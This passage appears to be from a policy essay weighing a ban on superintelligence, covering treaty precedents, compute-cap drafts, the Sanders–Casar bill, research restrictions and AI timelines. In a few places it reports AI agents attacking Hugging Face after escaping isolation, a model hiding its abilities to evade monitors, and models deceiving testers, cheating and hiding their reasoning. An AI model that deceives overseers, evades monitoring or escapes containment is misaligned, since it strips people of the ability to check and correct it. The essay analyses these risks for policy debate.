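The protocol on blinding laser weapons is the clearest case of states acting before the harm. Armies had prototypes and a Chinese manufacturer had begun to advertise such a weapon, but no soldier was known to have been blinded by one in battle. Eye doctors could explain exactly what a laser does to a retina, so negotiators did not have to speculate about the injury. They also kept the ban narrow. It does not forbid research, and armies may still use lasers to measure distances, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

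The 1977 convention is a better match for a danger that is still hypothetical. Its negotiators recorded earthquakes and tsunamis as examples of what it would cover, although no army knew how to cause either on purpose. Governments agreed to forbid something that science might make possible later. This was easy to agree to because they did not have the weapons they were forbidding, and the convention explicitly protects peaceful uses such as making rain for farmers.

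The Biological Weapons Convention is stricter, because it forbids states even to develop the weapons. Martin and Kelly think an AI treaty would have many of the convention's problems. The same research can serve medicine or war, and cheating is hard to detect. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale. Still, 189 states have joined, and Martin and Kelly judge that the convention has arguably made biological weapons much less of a danger despite its weak enforcement.

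The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample to the claim that states ban only things they don't need. The chemicals it controls were profitable and useful, and companies had sold them for decades. Two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers were still arguing about its cause when governments signed the protocol in September 1987. The first version only froze production of the main chemicals and then cut it by half. Governments did not agree on a complete phase-out until 1990, when the evidence was much stronger. Supporters of pacing can therefore cite Montreal as easily as supporters of a ban can.

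The failed attempt to ban human cloning by treaty is a discouraging precedent. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning people to produce babies, a practice hardly any government defended. But the United States and others wanted the treaty to forbid cloning embryos for medical research as well, and countries that allowed this research refused. After years of argument, the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Governments failed to ban even the practice that hardly any of them defended because they could not agree on what else to include. A coalition against superintelligence could break up in the same way if some members also wanted to ban weaker systems.

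### The talks on autonomous weapons

None of those bans was based on a lack of human control. The closest precedent on that point is the attempt to ban lethal autonomous weapons, often called killer robots. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, a person activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know what it will hit, when, or where. Only some of these weapons use AI.

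The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, objects that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and call off an attack that would do disproportionate harm to civilians. It is hard to see how a commander can do either without knowing what the target will be.

Campaigners want to preserve *meaningful human control*. The term has no agreed definition, but most versions require that the operator understands how the weapon behaves, knows enough about where it will operate, can limit its targets and the length of its mission, and can call it off. A ship's crew might meet these requirements when they switch on an automatic gun for ten minutes in open sea to shoot down incoming missiles, but the operator of a drone that spent a week over a city looking for anyone who matched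 a description would not. Diplomats have lately preferred the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In early 2026 the group recorded that one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that do not allow such control.

States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, to which the laser protocol also belongs. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly urged them to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". A group of government experts did so and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a UN transcript of the presentation, the experts reached consensus by leaving open what kind of instrument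 would contain the elements, and therefore whether it would be binding.

Support for negotiations was broad by then. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. But the convention's review conference in November decided by consensus, so any of the 128 member states could block a proposal. A few days before the conference ended, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia were likely to resist binding rules.

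The conference closed early on 21 November without a commitment to a binding treaty, despite a proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to open negotiations on one. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

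Diplomats and campaigners disagreed about the result. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling it a "significant achievement" because the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talk while the weapons were already enabling atrocities.

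The talks on autonomous weapons give some support to advocates of a ban on superintelligence. Most of the world's governments now treat a lack of human control as a reason for binding international rules, without waiting for a catastrophe. If it is wrong to let a machine make one lethal decision, it would seem worse to let it make every decision.

Losing control of a superintelligent system differs from giving up control over an autonomous drone's strikes. An army that launches such a drone has chosen not to control each strike, and it can usually stop launching drones. Loss of control over a superintelligent system would mean that people could not regain it even if they all wanted to. The case against autonomous drones also rests largely on the laws of war, which do not apply to a company training a model in peacetime.

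The talks on autonomous weapons are more worrying as a guide to what governments will agree to. A few military powers have held up a treaty even though these weapons already exist, their danger is clear without a theory of superintelligence, and a ban would leave armies with all their other weapons. Governments got around this problem with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 by negotiating outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without the United States, Russia or China. That worked to some extent because each country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer. A superintelligence treaty that left out the countries building it would not protect anyone, including its members.

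### Where the precedents stop helping

Most of the earlier bans covered a narrow class of things, left governments with alternatives that did the same job, and placed almost no burden on ordinary people. For example, armies that are forbidden to blind enemy soldiers can still shoot at them. Fridge makers had to change their chemicals, but chemical companies were developing replacements, and people went on buying fridges.

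Superintelligence is different on all these points. Its developers expect it to be useful in nearly every industry, and if they are right, nothing else could replace it. Martin and Kelly observe that binding rules are harder to agree on when they restrict more valuable interests and when the risk is less certain, and they admit that no earlier agreement fits AI well. One partial answer is that there may be a substitute. Systems like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI might deliver most of the medical and scientific benefits without acting on their own, although nobody has yet shown that they can. If they could, a ban would look more like the Montreal Protocol.

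The weapons treaties are also limited because they mostly target a purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to make a vaccine. The same approach to AI would permit superintelligence for peaceful uses, but the owner's good intentions offer no protection if the owner cannot control the system. A ban based on loss of control would have to forbid superintelligence itself, whoever builds it and for whatever reason. The Montreal Protocol works roughly this way, with a few exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. It has the advantage that each chemical it lists has a formula, which a chemist can test for.

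### What existing AI rules require

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI, but only where the party considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party may then decide that neither is needed. Druzin and colleagues criticise the convention for not addressing the risk of extinction.

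The European Union deals with loss of control more directly. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always examine, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is easier to meet than the one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

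Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories have promised to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. On paper this is a small moratorium, since a company that cannot show acceptable risk has to stop. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to review by EU officials, so the code lacks the outside judgement that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

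Both the Act and the convention also largely exempt research and development on systems not yet available to users. A ban on superintelligence would apply at that stage. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so rules that apply only once a product is on the market might not have covered them.

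## What exactly would be banned, and can it be defined?

Unlike the chemicals in the Montreal Protocol, superintelligence has no chemical formula, so a ban must identify it by something else that an inspector or a court could recognise. Drafters have used the amount of computing that goes into a system, its capabilities and its behaviour, and most of their texts combine at least two of these.

### Banning large training runs

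Training an AI system takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Developers count them in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single calculation. A limit in FLOP has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate the total before starting. For most language models it is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the words, or parts of words, that it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

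In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, three years before Miotti called for an immediate prohibition. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and would have been legal. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the treaty would have banned its development, possession and use. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have had to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. The draft also banned any system that met its definition of human-level AI or superintelligence, however little computing it took.

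Scher and colleagues chose the same strict limit two years later. Their agreement forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. They acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they set the limit low because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

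Some well-known models already exceed the proposed compute limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody would be allowed to train another model on that scale.

An Nvidia H100, a chip many AI companies use, performs at most 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to perform 10²².

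*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is more detailed and comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Bostrom was answering. It adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP for *post-training*, the further training a model receives after its initial training. Any training of a model older than the treaty would count as post-training, so companies could not get around the ban by continuing to improve existing models. An international agency could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars if two-thirds of its council agreed. These exceptions are necessary because a FLOP limit applies to large models whether or not they are dangerous.

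The rule for counting operations must also be written carefully. Miotti's draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do much of their training with shorter, less precise numbers, so a company could claim that most of its operations were exempt. The later draft uses the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### Banning capabilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, tries to describe the danger itself. Its numbers are S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. According to the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence means an AI that meets either of two conditions:

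- it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or
- it "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government".

The ban on such systems would be permanent, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence allows for lifting one.

The bill uses computing power only to decide which systems to pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, found the same figure in the sponsors' section-by-section summary. This threshold is ten times Scher and colleagues' strict limit, so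 the pause would not affect DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B.

The pause would last until the department had its staff and rules. In the meantime, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

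Casar has also drawn attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for, a much weaker rule than a ban.

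### Banning behaviour

More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which appeared in September 2025 during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. The Call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. The signatories left the choice of limits to negotiators, but the organisers suggested some. Several concern what people do with AI, such as giving it command of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Two concern loss of control and would forbid systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human permission, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

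Rules of this kind need no definition of intelligence, because they prohibit actions, such as a program spreading itself across the internet, regardless of how intelligent the program is. However, the words "without explicit human permission" leave a large gap, because a company that wants its AI to build a more capable successor will give it permission.

| Text | What it would forbid | What it would do short of a ban | Who could change the limits |
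|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | Regulate systems above 10²¹ | A yearly conference, later an agency |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some research | Approve and monitor training above 10²² | A council led by the US and China |
| If Anyone Builds It | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³; AI able to destroy humanity | Require reports on training above 10²² | The agency's head, then its council |
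| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | AI that surpasses people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Pause systems from 10²⁵ operations, then require approval | The head of the new department, for the 10²⁵ figure |
| Global Call, 2025 | Dangerous behaviour and uses | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators |

### Definitions that apply too late or too early

Critics of a ban argue that none of these triggers would work. A capability test may come too late, because a system that could overthrow a government would be dangerous before anyone had finished testing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, gave the new agency the task of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The agency could do that only if somebody had already broken the ban and the system could not prevent its own destruction.

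No one can directly test whether a system could destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer this from tests of separate skills, such as hacking, persuasion and pathogen design. These tests can mislead because a model may hide its abilities, as GPT-6 Astra could when OpenAI told it to evade monitors.

A definition loose enough to apply early may cover systems that millions of people already use. The September summary by Sanders and Casar covered any AI that could "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "a broad range" of fields or tasks. Current models write working software, translate between dozens of languages and find security flaws that no human had noticed. A prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range. Miotti's draft has the same weakness, since it bans AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks".

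The sponsors seem to have noticed the problem. Under the definition in the press release 20 days later, a system had to exceed human performance, not just match it, and to do so in "most domains" instead of "a broad range". They also dropped a reference to "undermining" the US government, which a flood of AI propaganda might arguably do.

The new wording is better, but it doesn't specify which humans a system must beat. Most adults cannot prove a new theorem or speak Japanese, so a system could surpass the average person at almost everything long before it surpassed the best specialists.

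The number of domains also depends on how someone divides them. Suppose an AI system beats people at translation, chess and programming but not at running a company or leading a negotiation. It wins in three of five domains, which is a majority. If a lawyer divides running a company into hiring, budgeting, sales and planning, the same system wins in only three of eight and falls outside the ban. Stan's wording, "most domains or tasks", leaves even more room for this because there are far more tasks than domains.

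The bill's precursor characteristics, such as deceptiveness, are also hard to define. Current models already try to deceive people, as one agent did in AISI's tests. If any ability to deceive is enough, the bill would ban today's leading models, although Casar, who looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI, says it would not pause all AI. If only a high degree of deceptiveness counts, someone has to set the threshold.

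Even the word "superintelligence" is becoming less clear. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". American diplomats who followed that instruction in treaty talks would use almost the same name for the banned systems and for every chatbot. A treaty would have to define its terms more carefully than the Statement on Superintelligence does.

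### A compute limit weakens with time

A limit on computation, measured in FLOP, avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but it restricts how much computation a system uses rather than what the system can do. Developers can make systems more capable without exceeding the limit by finding ways to use computation more efficiently.

Suppose that better methods multiply what developers can get from each FLOP by *g* every year. A run at the limit will then match a run that uses ten times as much computing today after

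log 10 / log *g* years.

With threefold improvement a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years, and with sixfold improvement, after about 1.3 years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. That is slightly less than threefold a year, and their margin of error was wide.

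| Years from now | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's run of (threefold improvement) | (sixfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

The limits proposed in draft treaties have already become looser as training methods have improved. Miotti proposed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, and Scher and colleagues proposed the same limit in 2025. If methods improved threefold a year, the limit in 2025 allowed a model that would have needed nine times as much computing to train in 2023. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained with four times the limit. At the same rate of improvement, a developer could match it without exceeding the limit about 15 months later.

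A ban on large training runs might slow this process, because researchers test many of their ideas in those runs and some improvements only help at large scale. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be, because no country has tried such a ban.

Developers can also make a system more capable without further training by letting a model reason for longer, having it attempt a problem a thousand times and keeping the best answer, or running many copies that divide up the work. As a rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion FLOP to produce one token. Once trained, it could therefore produce about 5 trillion tokens with 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount that would reach the training limit. In the Hugging Face attack, which relied on this kind of effort, more than a thousand agents shared their findings over several days.

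The drafts would permit much of this. Scher and colleagues want to preserve the use of existing AI. Under the treaty on the book's website, methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, do not count as methods used to create frontier models. Inspectors with access to large clusters of chips might still notice unusually heavy use, but a limit on training would give them no reason to forbid it.

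### Lowering the limit

Supporters of a compute limit reply that it can be lowered over time. Miotti wrote into his treaty that dangerous AI would need less computing over time, and he required states to meet at least once a year to review the limit. Yearly reviews are slow for this purpose. If efficiency triples each year, the strongest legal model could gain as much between two reviews as it would from three times the computing. With monthly reviews, the gain would be equivalent to only about 10% more computing.

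The treaty on the book's website would allow much quicker changes. The head of the agency could lower a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the agency's council approved it. One official could therefore outlaw a company's work overnight. That official would also need to know how much methods had improved, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep that secret.

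A falling limit also affects more and more people. If methods improve threefold a year, the agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep the strongest legal model from becoming more capable. The strict limit would then fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years, or about 2.6 years if methods improve sixfold a year. Today, Scher and colleagues would not even require monitoring below 10²² FLOP. At that limit, the ban would cover work that 16 chips can do in a week, which is within reach of many universities and small companies. Lowering the limit can therefore hold capabilities down for some years, but a moratorium meant to last decades would also have to slow the improvement in methods.

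### Laws that work with imprecise terms

Legislators often use terms that nobody can define exactly. American law has required since 1938 that new drugs be safe, without specifying how many side effects are too many. The Food and Drug Administration decides case by case before a drug goes on sale, and companies still develop new ones. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, people can go to prison for agreements "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could describe almost any contract. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1913 against defendants who argued that it was too vague. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law often makes a person's fate depend on judging a matter of degree correctly.

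But courts do strike down some vague laws. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that lengthened the sentences of people whose earlier crimes had involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was, so nobody could tell in advance what the rule covered. A programmer facing 20 years in prison because a system surpassed humans "across most domains" could make a similar complaint. The Standard reports that the bill's prison sentences would apply to people who break certain provisions recklessly, which partly answers this complaint. In criminal law, recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, so an honest mistake about a borderline system should not be enough for a prison sentence.

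Requiring approval in advance is a better way to deal with a vague definition. Under the bill, companies would have to submit their plans before developing advanced AI and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Developers would not have to guess whether a future system counted as superintelligent, because an official would decide before the work began. The definition would still be vague, but the consequence would be a refused application instead of a prison sentence. As under any licensing system, officials could decide arbitrarily or favour a rival, so companies would want a right of appeal.

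The treaty on the book's website avoids the question in another way. It defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no court could test. But it also requires everyone to assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. Whether somebody has broken the treaty therefore depends on a count of operations, and the definition serves only to explain the treaty's purpose. Speed limits work in a similar way. They are meant to prevent dangerous driving, but exceeding one is illegal even on an empty road.

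Imprecise terms cause more trouble in treaties than in domestic law, because there may be no court to settle what they mean. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one. Although the treaty has never entered into force, nearly every state has stopped testing. But the United States has accused Russia of carrying out very small tests that violate the ban as the United States interprets it. An AI treaty would face more disputes like this, because AI has no equivalent of a large explosion that everyone would recognise as a violation.

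The objection shows that a single sentence cannot define superintelligence for legal purposes, but not that states cannot write a workable ban. They could combine a numerical limit on computing, a regulator who decides borderline cases, and a capability definition to cover systems that gain dangerous abilities with little computing. Supporters would have to accept that such a ban would inevitably forbid some harmless systems and need frequent revision.

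### What research restrictions would cost

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that contributes to the most advanced AI, to stop better methods from undermining the limit. They would also restrict research that makes cheating harder to detect, which could include ways of training a large model on many small groups of chips in different places. Interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would help officials identify violators.

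The boundary of these restrictions is hard to draw, although Scher and colleagues describe them as narrowly targeted. The treaty on the book's website lists the methods used to create frontier models, including the design of neural networks, the procedures that adjust their parameters, the choice and generation of training data, and ways of spreading work across chips. Much of academic machine learning is research on these same methods. A better way of choosing training data could help a hospital read scans and also help a company build superintelligence, and a researcher often cannot tell in advance which use will matter more. The agency could also redraw the boundary at short notice, so a doctoral student's research could become illegal halfway through a thesis.

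These restrictions would affect people whom a compute limit would not, such as a mathematician working at a whiteboard. If governments also restricted publication, other scientists could not check results or build on them, and mistakes would take longer to correct.

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to respect the "freedom indispensable for scientific research", though they may limit it by law for the general welfare if the limits are compatible with the nature of the right. China has ratified the covenant, but the United States has only signed it, so American researchers would rely on the First Amendment instead. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, although the government may still regulate it for a strong enough reason.

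Governments have restricted dangerous research before. US law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Better AI training methods would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs, because far more people understand them and can test them on ordinary computers.

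The pause on gain-of-function research is closer to what a temporary AI ban would require. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Some virologists objected that the pause also covered work needed for vaccines and treatments, and the government later exempted several projects. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a review process. The pause shows that a government can interrupt a field of research without ending it. But it applied only to a small number of publicly funded projects, whereas an AI ban would have to cover private companies and thousands of researchers.

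Restricting research could also defeat the purpose of a moratorium, which is justified only if researchers use the time to make advanced AI safer. Safety research and capability research overlap. Researchers began training models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI follow human intentions, but the technique also helped turn language models into commercial products. A strict rule would have forbidden this work, while a lax one would let companies continue almost any research by calling it safety research. The treaty on the book's website would let two-thirds of the agency's council approve exceptions for safety evaluations, but evaluations only reveal a model's faults. Researchers would also need permission to try new training methods that might correct those faults, and such methods are the most likely to make AI more capable.

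## Is a ban premature?

Even a well-drafted ban could come too early. Some critics think superintelligence is so far off that nobody yet knows what to forbid. Others expect it sooner but think developers will learn to control AI by building it and correcting what goes wrong. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now accept that the danger may be near, but they want to slow development rather than stop it.

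### How far off is superintelligence?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known scientist to argue that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun thinks they never learn how the physical world behaves, which a small child learns by watching and touching things. He also argues that they cannot plan properly because they have no internal model of the world in which to try out actions. In 2023 he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one.

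One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes an answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the formula gives an answer of 1,000 tokens a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens almost no chance. Its weak point is the assumption that a model can't recover from an error. Newer models check their work, and a programming agent can run its code and see that it fails. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Claude Mythos succeeded 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Errors evidently don't accumulate as the formula predicts, though success at software tasks doesn't settle LeCun's point about the physical world.

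If LeCun is right, nobody can yet build superintelligence, so banning it would have no immediate benefit. The limits on large training runs used to enforce the ban would still stop useful work.

Forecasters disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which respondents forecast when most of the survey's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To meet the survey's demanding definition, a system must be on sale and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by 25% gives roughly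 a 20% chance within 13 years, even on this slow forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects faster progress but has changed its dates repeatedly. It became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027. The group's December 2025 model gave typical dates of May 2031 for AI that writes software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why Kokotajlo had moved his own date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

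The group replaced the August forecast within three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%.

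Their main reason was a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even in the most aggressive of the August forecasts, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

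The forecasts also depend on assumptions that nobody has measured well. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the group's model and changed how fast AI gets better at judging whether higher test scores reflect real improvement. In the original model, this skill grows as quickly as the rest of an AI's research judgement. When it grows at a sixth of that speed, the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

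In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects more broadly that test designers favour tasks with a clear pass or fail, while real work is messier. He finds that in data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasters' trends predicted.

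However, the sceptics' own record is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most people had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage 3.4-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. The Mythos result came within 20 minutes of that before the survey had closed.

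These forecasts do not establish when superintelligence will arrive. But anyone who calls a ban premature because superintelligence is distant must be confident that it is distant, and even the slower forecast gives about a one-in-five chance that it will arrive before 2039.

### Learning by building

A person can expect very capable AI soon and still think a ban is premature. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who don't fear extinction expect human-level AI to arrive soon but to take a long time to transform the world.

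Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to use those products. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes, however capable the system is.

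Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a system can change the world only as far as people give it access to money, machines and networks, so operators can keep control by ordinary means, such as limiting its permissions, recording its actions, auditing it and installing automatic cut-offs. None of these methods requires solving alignment first. They want governments to make society more resilient to AI failures, and they oppose restricting the technology to a few approved developers, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

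The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. OpenAI would have caught the agents if it had used its monitors, which suggests a lapse in ordinary security practice. But OpenAI had also tried and failed to isolate the agents, and isolation is an ordinary security practice too.

The argument is weakest inside AI companies. Hospitals adopt new tools slowly, but an AI developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. If METR's estimate is correct, this is already speeding up progress. A defender could answer that skill at AI research doesn't bring mastery of other fields. ronbodkin cites an argument by Tom Reed that, in most fields outside programming, developers will get the data they need for superintelligence only by deploying AI throughout the economy. Slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals and banks would then limit developers' progress.

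In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret, self-accelerating burst of AI progress. This narrows the dispute to whether such a system is coming soon, a question that depends on uncertain forecasts.

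Critics of a ban also argue that safety researchers need capable systems to study, and that some of their best tools, such as monitors that read a model's written reasoning, exist only because developers built such systems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits GPT-4 as the first model that could reason productively in writing. A ban after GPT-3 in 2020 would have left researchers without the method they now rely on to catch misbehaving agents.

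That was a good argument against stopping in 2020, but it is a weaker one against stopping now. Researchers can already study models that cheat, recognise tests and hide their reasoning, but they cannot yet reliably correct any of these faults. Further progress may also make alignment harder to check. Pachocki expects today's methods to work less well as models become more aware of when they are being tested. He thinks AI will help with safety work, but probably not fast enough to keep pace with training if it accelerates.

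### Would a slower pace be enough?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could catch up. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out what a law might require and dismissed stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

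Amodei's most specific measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. The agency could also block models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not propose any levels.

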